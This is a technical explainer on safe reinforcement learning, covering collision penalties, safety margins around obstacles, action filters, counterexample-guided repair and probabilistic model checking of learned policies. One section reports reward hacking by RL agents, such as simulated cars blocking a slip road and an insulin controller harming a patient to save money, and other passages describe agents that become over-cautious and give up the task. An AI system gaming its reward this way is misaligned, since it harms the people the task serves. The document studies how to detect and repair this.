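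Some games have more than one equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach. When two agents meet head-on in a corridor, they pass safely if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. Since shaping acts like a change in the starting values, a slightly higher potential along one side can decide which habit they learn. Both habits are equally safe while the agents are paired with each other, but an agent that has learned to keep left will collide with a new one that keeps right.

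## Changing what is optimal: penalties, margins and constraints

If every policy that avoids a failure earns less reward than the failing policy, the developer has to change which policy earns the most. The usual method is reward augmentation, adding a reward or penalty that is not potential-based. Unlike with shaping, a penalty for being in a state, or for an event such as a collision, is not cancelled later, so policies that avoid it move up the ranking. The invariance theorem no longer applies, so the developer has to check for side effects like the circling that the bonuses rewarded.

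### How large a collision penalty should be

The simplest augmentation is a larger penalty for collisions. Let C be the size of this penalty on the grid, where it has been 100 so far. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out discounting and the cost of the steps before a crash.

Suppose the agent can take a ten-move route with collision risk p or a safe detour of twelve moves. The short route is worth 91 if it succeeds and −C if it ends in a collision, so on average it is worth

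(1 − p) × 91 − p × C = 91 − p × (91 + C)

The detour is worth 89, so it is the better choice when p is greater than 2/(91 + C), which is about 1 per cent when C = 100.

The agent can also avoid everyone until the 100 steps run out, which gives a return of −100. If the best route to the goal succeeds with probability q, attempting it has an expected return of 91q − C(1 − q), so waiting is better when q is below (C − 100)/(C + 91).

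| Collision penalty C | The detour pays if the risk is above | Waiting pays if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | never |
| 100 | 1.0% | never |
| 200 | 0.7% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 98% |

With a penalty of 1,000, an agent that would reach the goal four times out of five has a higher expected return if it waits. A developer who counts only collisions would think the repair had worked, but the agent no longer crosses the grid. A larger penalty can prevent collisions by making the agent abandon the task, so tests of a repair need to count time-outs as well as collisions.

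A penalty for running out of time makes waiting less attractive. If a time-out costs an extra 500, waiting is worth −600, and with C = 1,000 the agent gives up only when its chance of success is below about 37 per cent. The choice between the short route and the detour stays the same, because neither runs out of time.

Discounting changes both thresholds. In the earlier example, the agent on (5,3) meets someone on (5,4) in one attempt out of 20. With γ = 0.95, the direct route is worth 94 when it succeeds and the safe route is worth 82.9, so the two extra steps reduce the return by about 11 instead of 2. The detour is then better only if the risk is above 11.1/(94 + C). With C = 100, that threshold is 5.7 per cent, which is why the agent accepts a risk of 5 per cent. Raising C to about 130 makes the safe route optimal, as does raising γ to 0.96 with C still at 100.

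Discounting also reduces the loss from waiting, since a hundred steps now lower the return by about 20 instead of 100. Even at the original penalty of 100, this agent would do better to wait if its attempt had less than about a 41 per cent chance of success and failure meant an immediate crash.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Developers often find the size of a penalty by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which some finite penalty is certain to be enough. The analysis starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy could avoid failure forever. A car 5 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second has not crashed yet, but it is already outside this set.

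If the penalty for failure is above a certain threshold, every optimal policy provably avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel. These policies also earn as much as any policy that never fails. Penalties far above the threshold have the same effect, so in theory no penalty is too large.

The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that once failure is inevitable, it happens within a fixed number of steps. The last assumption matters because the agent discounts the penalty. Suppose an action earns 1 now and makes a crash certain 50 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is multiplied by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so it must exceed 194 to outweigh that reward. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, and it grows faster when γ is smaller.

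The grid with the patrolling opponent meets these conditions if the state includes the patrol's place in its cycle. With γ = 0.95, an agent that survives but never reaches the goal loses 1 per step, for a discounted total of 20. Crashing at any time is worse than this if C is above 20. The usual penalty of 100 is therefore more than enough, and an optimal agent that sees the whole state avoids every avoidable collision with the patrol. If a trained agent that sees the whole state still has avoidable collisions, it has not finished learning, and a larger penalty is the wrong repair.

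A large penalty is harmless only if the agent can do the task without risk. A very large penalty pushes the agent towards the best policy with no risk, and when no safe route exists, that policy is to wait. Every route in the table's example was risky, so a penalty of 1,000 made the agent give up.

Penalties work less well when the developer wants to allow a small risk. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or make a move that earns 1 and leads to failure. The risk limit permits this move 10 per cent of the time. If the penalty is below 10, always making the move is optimal, and if it is above 10, never making it is optimal. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, including failing every time. No penalty makes the 10 per cent policy the only optimal one, so a developer with a risk limit needs to state it as a constraint.

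### A penalty for coming close

A collision penalty is the same for a path that misses an obstacle by a millimetre and one that misses it by 10 centimetres. If each step is also penalised, the best policy takes the shortest path and almost touches the obstacle, which leaves no room for an obstacle slightly larger than expected. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested whether penalising closeness to obstacles would fix this.

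The task was to move the hand of a simulated robot arm past two upright pillars to a goal. The policy observed the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. It could learn roughly where the pillars stood because they drifted by at most 15 millimetres from positions that were the same in every episode. Their radius was always 30 millimetres in training. Hao then tested the policies with radii of up to 55 millimetres, a change the policies could not detect.

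The added penalty applied whenever the hand was less than 80 millimetres from the surface of a pillar. At a distance of d millimetres, the penalty per step was

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

The penalty is 1.5 at the surface, about 0.4 at 40 millimetres and 0 at 80. Robotics researchers call such a function an artificial potential field, but Hao calls the penalty a reward augmentation because it is not potential-based.

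With the closeness penalty, the hand passed 47.9 millimetres from the nearest pillar on average, compared with 9.6 millimetres without it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the hand reached the goal without touching a pillar. For the middle two rows, Hao left out the closeness penalty and instead multiplied the collision penalty by 25 or 50.

| Reward | Clearance in training (mm) | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 40 mm | Success, 55 mm | Runs with at least 50% success at 55 mm |
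|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 per step | 9.6 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Collision penalty 0.2, plus closeness penalty | 47.9 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

The closeness penalty made no significant difference to success when the pillars were the same size as in training. When the pillars were larger, success stayed above 88 per cent at every radius with the penalty, but fell below 10 per cent at the largest radius without it. The policies trained with the penalty succeeded using the same sensors, so most of the failures without it were avoidable.

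The policy couldn't observe the pillars, so it took the same path whatever their size, about 78 millimetres from the pillar's centre with the closeness penalty and 40 without it. A pillar with a radius of 55 millimetres therefore left an average clearance of about 23 millimetres with the penalty and blocked the path without it. The repair holds as long as the obstacle grows by less than the margin. At 55 millimetres the margin was already becoming too small, and the hand hit a pillar in 5.3 per cent of episodes.

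Raising the collision penalty produced a useful margin in only 1 or 2 of 10 runs. This fits the explanation that the collision penalty does not vary with distance outside the pillar. The drifting pillars give the agent some reason to keep away, which may be why the largest penalty increased the average clearance a little. Hao did not test penalties above 10 and does not rule out that a larger one would work.

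The margin made the path about 19 per cent longer, at 0.57 metres instead of 0.48. At the end of training, policies with the closeness penalty reached the goal in 93.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 99 per cent without it, and they mostly missed goals at the far edge of the area. When Hao doubled the weight of the penalty, 3 of 10 runs never learned to reach the goal. These effects are a milder form of the over-caution seen on the grid.

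Results were similar with two other learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. At the largest radius, success was about 85 per cent with the closeness penalty and at most about 5 per cent without it. At the training radius, however, success with the penalty was 14 percentage points lower for SAC and 11 points lower for TD3, mainly because two of the 20 runs with each algorithm failed to learn the task.

The hidden pillars were only partly responsible for the failures without the closeness penalty. Hao also trained policies that could observe the pillars' positions and the distance to their surfaces. Without the penalty, these still collided in 83.1 per cent of episodes at the largest radius, because the reward gave them little reason to avoid the pillars.

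The simulation makes the problem look worse in one respect than it would be on a real robot. The hand could pass through a pillar and still reach the goal, with a penalty of only 0.2 per step, so going through often lost less reward than going around. Hao let episodes continue after a collision because policies without the closeness penalty learned nothing useful when a collision ended the episode. Hao did not try the obvious alternative of varying the pillar size during training.

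### Constraints and counterexample-guided repair

Instead of choosing a penalty, a developer can state the requirement as a constraint and look for the policy with the highest return among those that never enter an unsafe state. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a way to repair an existing policy under such a constraint. In their method, a counterexample is a start state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. They assume a deterministic environment, so the start state determines the whole episode.

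The method first needs a measure of safety that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive elsewhere. On the grid, this could be the distance to the other agent minus 1, which is −1 in a collision and 0 when the two agents are on neighbouring cells. The safety value of a start state is the lowest number the measure reaches during the episode. If the distances are 4, 2, 1 and 3, the safety value is 0, and if they are 3, 1 and 0, it is −1.

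Computing this value exactly requires running the whole episode again after every small change to the policy. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate it. The repair then goes as follows:

1. Search for counterexamples and store them.
2. Train the critic until it gives a negative value to every stored start state from which the current policy fails.
3. Change the policy to maximise its return, subject to the critic's estimate being at least zero for every stored start state.
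4. Run the new policy from the stored start states. If any of them still leads to failure, go back to step 2.
5. Search for new counterexamples, add them to the store and repeat the process until the search finds none.

The critic needs repairing along with the policy because the policy could otherwise satisfy the constraint by exploiting the critic's errors. Suppose the critic gives a start state a value of 0.5 when its true value is −1. The constraint already appears to hold, so step 3 changes nothing and the failure remains.

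After the first change to the policy, the critic trains on the new policy's failures and may stop recognizing the old ones. The policy can then return to its original behavior and its original failures, and the loop can repeat this cycle forever. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe episodes in the critic's training data to prevent this.

The final policy is guaranteed to be safe only if the loop ends and the search in step 5 is a verifier, a program that finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A trained adversary can miss failures, so a loop that uses one shows only that the policy passes the stored cases and that the last search found nothing new. The loop is also not guaranteed to end, and Boetius and Leue presented the method without experiments, so it is unclear how often it ends in practice.

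A developer can also correct the actions in a failing run without changing the reward. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) does this for neural-network controllers in industrial systems. In one example, a car brakes too late to stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. The method finds where the gap is too short, then searches for a small change to the earlier control signal, such as braking sooner, that keeps the gap above 5 metres. It reruns the simulation with this change, repeats the search if a new violation appears, and adds the corrected run to the data for retraining the controller. The search can also suggest whether the failure was avoidable, since any correction it finds is a sequence of actions that would have succeeded.

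### Filters that block unsafe actions

Another option is to leave the policy as it is and add a shield, or action filter, which checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe ones. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a filter with two policies. The task policy learns to earn reward, and the backup policy learns only to avoid unsafe states.

When the task policy proposes an action, the filter estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the probability is below a limit for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the action chosen by the backup policy.

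The step limits must add up to no more than the total risk the developer accepts. For a total of 5 per cent over 100 steps, an equal division gives 0.05 per cent per step. Moving from (5,3) to (5,4) exposes the agent to a collision risk of at least 5 per cent, so the filter blocks the move. The total probability of failure is guaranteed to stay within the accepted risk, provided that the backup policy meets this limit from every start state and the filter's estimates are correct. The guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one.

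The hard part is estimating the risks correctly. If the developer knows the environment's transition probabilities, the filter can compute the risks exactly, and the guarantee applies from the first step of training. Otherwise, the program has to learn the probabilities, or the risks themselves, from experience, and the filter may let unsafe actions through early on. Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound on how much experience is enough when the program learns the probabilities. For the grid with 1,296 states, a limit of 0.05 per cent per step and a look-ahead of ten steps, the bound is several trillion visits to every state-action pair, ignoring constant factors. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, and far less training was often enough in the experiments.

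They compared the filter with other methods on small problems with a fixed safety target. The table gives the results for the version of the filter that learns the risks directly and for Q-learning with a tuned penalty for violations. Higher returns are better, and all returns in Media Streaming are negative.

| Problem | Target | Filter: safe episodes | Filter: return | Penalty: safe episodes | Penalty: return |
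|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 96% | 96.1% | −21.7 | 97.5% | −22.3 |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 99.8% | 0.998 | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.67 | 98.5% | 0.41 |
| Colour World | 95% | 99.6% | 0.91 | 99.8% | 1.00 |

The filter met the target in all four problems, but a well-chosen penalty did equally well on one and better on another. The filter's clearest advantage was on the second bridge problem, where the penalty missed the target and gave a lower return. Ordinary Q-learning, with neither a filter nor a penalty, was safe in 98.6 per cent of episodes there and had a return of 0.99. Reaching 99.5 per cent with the filter therefore lowered the return by about a third, although the filter's results varied a lot between runs.

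Filters can make an agent over-cautious in larger problems too. In three simulated navigation tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli used a learned model of the environment to estimate risk. The filter reduced the violation rate by a factor of 9 to 23, but the agent kept only 78, 38 and 43 per cent of the return it earned without the filter. In the video game Seaquest, by contrast, the filtered agent earned a higher return than the unfiltered one, possibly because following the safety rules there was similar to playing well.

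Goodall and Belardinelli note that reward shaping can also speed up learning in their framework. The guarantee holds for any task policy, so shaping cannot break it as long as the filter's risk estimates are correct. However, shaping can cause the task policy to keep proposing blocked actions. The program gives these actions a value of 0 to prevent this, and the convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so no permitted action is worth less. Potential-based shaping lowers every permitted action's value by Φ(s). If Φ(s) is 5, a permitted action that was worth 3 is now worth −2, which is less than the blocked action's 0. The agent would stay safe because the filter still blocks the action. The same problem can occur on the grid without shaping, since most moves there have a reward of −1. A simple solution is to leave blocked actions out when choosing the highest-valued one.

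A filter does not repair the task policy, so removing the filter can bring the failures back. The filter also has to run during deployment and have the sensors it needs. Hao points out that a filter that checks the distance to an obstacle would not help a robot that can't see the obstacle, whereas a penalty in training can still teach that robot to keep a margin.

### Repairing the reward from feedback

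All these repairs assume that the developer can state what went wrong. Sometimes a person can see that one run is better than another but cannot write down the rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such comparisons to correct an existing reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want.

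The method keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction to it. It trains a policy on the current reward and shows a person pairs of runs, each with one run from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as an older or hand-written one. A neural network then learns the correction that best explains which runs the person preferred. The method retrains the policy with the corrected reward and repeats the process.

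The network needs a rule that connects rewards to preferences, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a person prefers a run with total reward A to one with total reward B with probability 1/(1 + e^(B − A)). Suppose a developer has forgotten the collision penalty on the grid, and collisions do not end the episode. The trained policy walks through the other agent for a total of 91, while the reference policy goes around for 89. The model predicts that a person will prefer the detour only 12 per cent of the time. If people nearly always prefer it, a correction of −10 for the colliding move lowers the trained policy's total to 81 and raises the predicted share to over 99.9 per cent.

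A bonus of 10 for the detour would explain the preference equally well, but it would also reward detours when nobody is in the way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two terms that discourage unnecessary corrections. One keeps the correction small for runs that the original reward ranked correctly. The other keeps it small for the preferred run when the ranking was wrong, so that the network lowers the reward of the other run instead. Both terms fade over time, in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

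They tested the method on four problems in which the original reward leads to bad behavior. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block a motorway slip road so that slower traffic cannot join. In another, a program that gives insulin to a diabetic patient saves money in ways that harm the patient's health. The other two concern lockdown rules in a pandemic and a gridworld where tomatoes need watering. After two rounds of corrections, the method clearly beat all the alternatives on three problems and matched the best of them on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and correcting the original one without the two extra terms. All the preferences were simulated using the true reward, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with real people. Each result is also an average over only three training runs.

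Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested the repaired rewards with more training than the repair had used. Performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic problems, but eventually got worse on the insulin problem, even though the reward no longer changed.

A likely reason is that the comparisons only cover behavior the policies showed during the repair. Further training can find new behavior that was never compared and that the corrected reward still overrates. This is consistent with one of their theorems, which guarantees, under strong assumptions including error-free preferences, that the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once further corrections no longer change it. The guarantee no longer covers the policy if more training changes it. A developer who trains for longer on a repaired reward therefore has to test the resulting policy again.

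## Reachability: probabilities, sets and test scenarios

Testing a repaired policy covers only the runs the tester tries. A developer who has a model of the environment can calculate where the policy could end up over all possible runs. Researchers call this reachability analysis, a name they use for three different calculations. In a model with a finite number of states, the result is a probability, such as how likely the agent on the grid is to ever collide. For a continuous system such as a car, the result is usually a set containing every position and speed the car could reach. When an adversary acts in the same system, the calculation can find the states from which some policy could stay safe whatever the adversary does.

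### The Markov chain of a fixed policy

Once the developer freezes the policy, no choices remain, and the agent moves between states with fixed probabilities. If the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions. This process is the induced Markov chain. Rewards do not appear in it, so the same check works whether the developer repaired the policy with shaping, a penalty or a constraint.

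Suppose the chain has four states: a start S, a state N near the goal, the goal and a crash. From S, the agent moves to N with probability 0.8 and stays at S with probability 0.2. From N, it reaches the goal with probability 0.7, crashes with probability 0.1 and returns to S with probability 0.2. The goal and the crash end the episode.

Let x_S and x_N be the probabilities of ever reaching the goal from S and N. Each is the average of the values of the next states, with the goal counting as 1 and the crash as 0:

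x_S = 0.8 · x_N + 0.2 · x_S

x_N = 0.7 + 0.2 · x_S

The first equation gives x_S = x_N, because staying at S only delays the agent. Putting this into the second gives 0.8 · x_N = 0.7, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.875 and crashes with probability 0.125. The crash probability is higher than 0.1 because the agent sometimes falls back to S and has to pass through N again.

Such equations can have more than one solution if the agent can get stuck. A state where it walks into a wall forever gives the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one, so programs first find the states from which the agent cannot reach the goal and set their values to 0.

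The probability of reaching the goal within k steps follows from the probabilities for k − 1 steps:

x_S(k) = 0.8 · x_N(k − 1) + 0.2 · x_S(k − 1)

x_N(k) = 0.7 + 0.2 · x_S(k − 1)

Both values are 0 for k = 0. With one step, the agent can reach the goal only from N, so x_N(1) = 0.7 and x_S(1) = 0. With two steps, x_S(2) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and x_N(2) is still 0.7. With three steps, x_S(3) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.672.

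These formulas resemble the Bellman equation. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) notes that the highest probability of reaching a goal equals the ordinary value function when entering the goal earns 1, everything else earns 0 and γ is 1. But with γ = 0.95, the value of S in the example is about 0.80 instead of 0.875, because discounting gives later arrivals less weight. A developer therefore cannot read success probabilities off a table of discounted Q-values.

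### An adversary that shifts the probabilities

Now suppose an adversary near N can shift up to 0.2 of the probability at N from the goal to the crash. If it always shifts the full amount, each step from N leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to a crash with probability 0.3. The probability of ever reaching the goal falls to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the probability of ever crashing triples to 0.375.

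| Steps allowed from S | Goal probability, no interference | Goal probability, full interference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.873 | 0.624 |
| No limit | 0.875 | 0.625 |

A developer who tests against both extremes equally often will measure a success rate of about 0.75. That figure is correct if the adversary picks between the extremes at random with equal probability, but an adversary can instead choose the actions most likely to cause a crash. The developer can therefore guarantee only the lowest success probability over everything the adversary may do, which is 0.625.

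When the adversary's choice is left open, the model is the same MDP that a trained adversary searches. The calculation finds the best attack in that MDP, so a trained adversary with a crash rate of only 0.3 in this example would have missed a stronger attack.

The same calculation works if the 0.2 represents the tester's ignorance rather than an opponent. If the tester knows only that the crash probability at N lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent's chance of reaching the goal is between 0.625 and 0.875. Models that use ranges instead of single probabilities are called interval models.

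### What a probabilistic model checker takes in and returns

Programs called probabilistic model checkers, the best known of which are PRISM and Storm, do these calculations on models with thousands or millions of states. The user supplies a model and a property. In PRISM's language, the model consists of variables, such as the two agents' rows and columns, and rules that define when each action is available and the probability of each outcome if an agent takes it.

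The user writes the property in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic. For the chain above, the checker would return 0.875 for `P=? [F goal]`, the probability of ever reaching the goal, and 0.672 for `P=? [F<=3 goal]`, the probability of reaching it within three steps. If the adversary's choice is open, it would return 0.625 for `Pmin=? [F goal]`, the lowest probability of reaching the goal over all the adversary's strategies. A property can also include a threshold, and the answer is then yes or no. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must reach its goal without colliding on the way, with a probability of at least 0.99.

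A program has to run a neural network on a state to find out which action it selects there. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, begins at the start state and runs the network to get an action. It adds every state that this action can lead to, runs the network on each of those, and continues until no new states appear. The resulting chain leaves out everything the policy never reaches, so it can be much smaller than the full model. Storm then computes the probability numerically over the whole chain, with only a small rounding error.

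A checker can also leave the policy's choices open and compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines these maximum and minimum probabilities and notes that a policy that maximises the chance of reaching a set of states also minimises the chance of avoiding it. These bounds help a developer judge how much a repair could achieve. In Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes, Gross reports that the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822. If a trained policy reaches it with probability 0.75, better choices can remove about 7 percentage points of its 25 per cent failure rate, and the other 18 are due to the slippery ice.

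### How a chain can mislead

A policy that acts well in almost every state does not necessarily have a low probability of failure, as Gross's experiments show. He had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training, and checked every network with Storm. In one task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel left.

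One of the networks met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. Gross's method then gave the language model the states where the network was wrong and asked it to correct the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4 per cent, so the repair would have looked successful by that measure, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The remaining errors evidently included a state on the taxi's route, whereas the earlier errors had been in places the taxi never went. After the language model received the result from Storm, one more change restored the probability to 1.

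The calculation covers only the specified property. All six networks that the language models wrote for the two-job task completed both jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a third job, four of them still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The first check could not have shown this difference because its episodes ended after the second job.

The chain must also match the policy as deployed. If the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, so the computed probability applies to the network combined with this rule. A real taxi that stood still in such cases might run out of time instead.

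A checker takes the model's probabilities as given. If the developer estimated them from recorded episodes, errors can enter in at least three ways.

**Merged states.** Suppose an agent has to pass through two gaps, and an opponent covers each of them half the time. A chain that records only the agent's position gives a probability of 1/2 for passing each gap and 1/4 for passing both. The true probability of passing both is 1/2 if the opponent always covers both gaps or neither, and 0 if it always covers exactly one. The estimate for each gap is correct, but the chain does not record what the first gap revealed about the second.

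This is easy to get wrong when the policy observes only part of the state. With two agents on the grid, the chain needs up to 1,296 states, but if the policy observes only its own agent's cell, a developer may build a chain with just 36 states, one for each cell. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to bridge maintenance, avoids this error by keeping the environment's full states in the chain. In each state, the program computes what the policy would observe, gets an action from the policy, and applies that action to the full state.

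**Few samples.** The true crash probability at N is 0.1, but if the recorded episodes include only 20 visits to N, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of them ended in a crash. The estimated chain then has no link from N to the crash, and the checker returns a crash probability of exactly 0. By the rule of three, 20 visits without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to about 0.15 per visit. If the chance of falling back to S is still 0.2, the probability of eventually crashing could then be about 0.15/0.8 = 0.19.

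An interval model can keep this uncertainty in the calculation. The Storm model checker supports interval MDPs, according to the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). However, intervals estimated from data hold only with a certain confidence, so the resulting guarantee does too.

Recorded episodes also reflect the behavior of any other agents present. If the developer estimated the chain while another agent patrolled a fixed route, the probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 at N describe encounters with that patrol. More such data will make these estimates more precise but won't correct them for a different opponent. A checker can find the worst case only if the model includes the opponent's position and possible moves.

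### Bounds for neural policies in continuous environments

Listing all the states is impossible when they are continuous. A pole can lean at any angle, so there are infinitely many start states and infinitely many chains. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by merging states in a way that can only overstate the danger. Their method, MOSAIC, works as follows:

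1. Divide the possible start states into boxes, each covering a range of angles and speeds.
2. Calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over a whole box. If the bounds show that the network always picks the same action there, keep the box. Otherwise, split it and try again.
3. Work out a new box that contains every state to which that action could lead.
4. Repeat this for the required number of steps, counting any box that touches the failure region as a failure.
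5. Give the resulting finite model to PRISM, which computes the highest probability of failure.

Randomness comes from faults in the controls. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice, so each box led to two new ones. Since every box contains all the states that the system could be in, the true probability of failure cannot be higher than the computed one.

Bacci and Parker tested networks on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Their analysis covered seven steps ahead and took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states, which grew to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting boxes to get tighter bounds. Training episodes had lasted up to 1,000 steps, so the guarantee covers a very short part of an episode.

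This method requires the policy to choose the same action in every state in a box. A policy that chooses at random might brake with probability 0.3 at one end of a box and 0.9 at the other. For such policies, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives each action an interval of probabilities, and the checker uses the worst value in that interval, as the adversary did at N.

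The bounds depend heavily on how the program groups the states. In one test, a car followed another that drove at a constant 28 metres per second. The lowest upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps was 0.031, which took 152 minutes to compute. A coarser grouping gave 0.62 in 29 minutes. In another test, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing. With rectangular groups, the program computed a bound of 0.63 in 30 minutes. With eight-sided groups, it proved in 33 minutes that the ball never stopped within 20 steps. So a high upper bound may come from a poor grouping rather than a dangerous policy.

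Even the lowest bound in the car test, 0.031, covers less than it seems to. The cars could start 3 metres apart, with the rear car travelling at 32 metres per second, which is 4 metres per second faster than the front car. The rear car can slow down by only 1 m/s², so it needs a gap of 8 metres to match the front car's speed. Even under full braking, it hits the front car after about 0.8 seconds. If the bound holds for this start state, the seven steps must end before then.

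More recent work covers more kinds of policies but doesn't remove these limits. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks a given policy that chooses its actions probabilistically, in a finite model, where no merging is needed. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) consider networks with memory, whose next action depends on an internal state as well as the current observation. Bounding every possible internal state often gives inconclusive results, so they run the policy to sample the internal states that occur in practice, then estimate how often it fails, with a statistical error bound. This estimate is weaker than an upper bound that holds with certainty, but the method also works for several cooperating agents.

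Gross's models had at most 16,496 states, and his networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For cars in ordinary traffic, Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers it infeasible to verify a policy in advance for every possible situation. She also points out that any update to the policy requires a new verification, so each repair does too. She proposes checking actions during driving instead, as action filters do.

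### Reachable sets of continuous systems

A check during driving often leaves out probabilities and computes only which states are possible. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can change its speed by between −8 and 2 m/s². After two seconds, it will be 24 to 44 metres further on and moving at 4 to 24 metres per second. Its reachable set at that moment contains every combination of position and speed it could have.

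The exact set usually has an awkward shape, so programs compute a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. The simplest one here is a box containing all positions from 24 to 44 metres and all speeds from 4 to 24 metres per second. This box includes a car that is 44 metres ahead at 4 metres per second, although only a car that accelerates the whole time gets that far. The program computes such a box for every short interval within the two seconds. If none of the boxes contains a collision, the car is certainly safe for those two seconds. If one of them does, the collision may be possible, or it may lie in a part of the box that the car cannot reach.

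Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used such sets to supervise a one-tenth-scale racing car. A learned or conventional controller proposes an action, and the program computes the set of positions the car could reach over the next moments if it takes that action. If this set overlaps an obstacle or the predicted set of another car, a simpler safety controller takes over. The program does not use the first controller's internals, so it works for any policy.

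The prediction assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction for a short time. An adversary that swerves breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. The program could instead include every movement the other car can make, but this set grows quickly, and the safety controller would take over much more often.

Such a set covers only what can follow from one situation, so it does not establish safety in general, as Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*. Establishing general safety requires a set of states that contains no failures and that the system never leaves once inside, whatever disturbances occur.

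### Test scenarios from a shrinking drivable area

Reachable sets can also help a tester create difficult situations without training an adversary. The drivable area is the set of places the car can reach without hitting anything. Other traffic shrinks this area, and a small area leaves the car few ways to avoid a collision.

Suppose the car from the last example is on a two-lane road. If we ignore the time it takes to change lanes, after two seconds it can be anywhere in a 20-metre stretch of either lane, which gives 40 metres in total. A lorry in the right lane, with its rear 34 metres ahead at that time, leaves 10 metres of that lane free. Another car that blocks the left lane from 30 metres onwards leaves 6 metres there. If the tester moves the lorry 8 metres closer, the total drops from 16 metres to 8.

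In 2018, Althoff and Lutz proposed generating tests by changing the traffic until the drivable area is small. Klischat and Althoff used evolutionary algorithms to search for such traffic in 2019. A tester stops before the area reaches zero, because no policy could pass a test with no drivable area.

The over-approximation has the opposite effect here. If a set that is too large leaves no drivable area, the exact set leaves none either, and a collision is unavoidable. If some area remains, the car may not be able to reach any of it, so a small drivable area suggests but does not prove that a collision is avoidable.

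The drivable area also does not depend on the tested policy. A scenario with little room is hard for any driver, but the policy may handle it well and fail somewhere easier. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training an adversary on two signals: an estimate of how likely the tested car is to crash, and a measure of whether a crash is still physically avoidable. The adversary looks for situations where a crash is likely but physically avoidable.

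Ruan and colleagues measure avoidability by comparing the gap between the cars with the distance the tested car needs to stop if it brakes immediately and as hard as possible. A car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer around the other one, so they also include how far it could move sideways before impact. They use a simple formula at each moment rather than computing a reachable set. The formula includes only the tested car and the adversary, so it may treat a swerve as possible when a wall or a third car is in the way.

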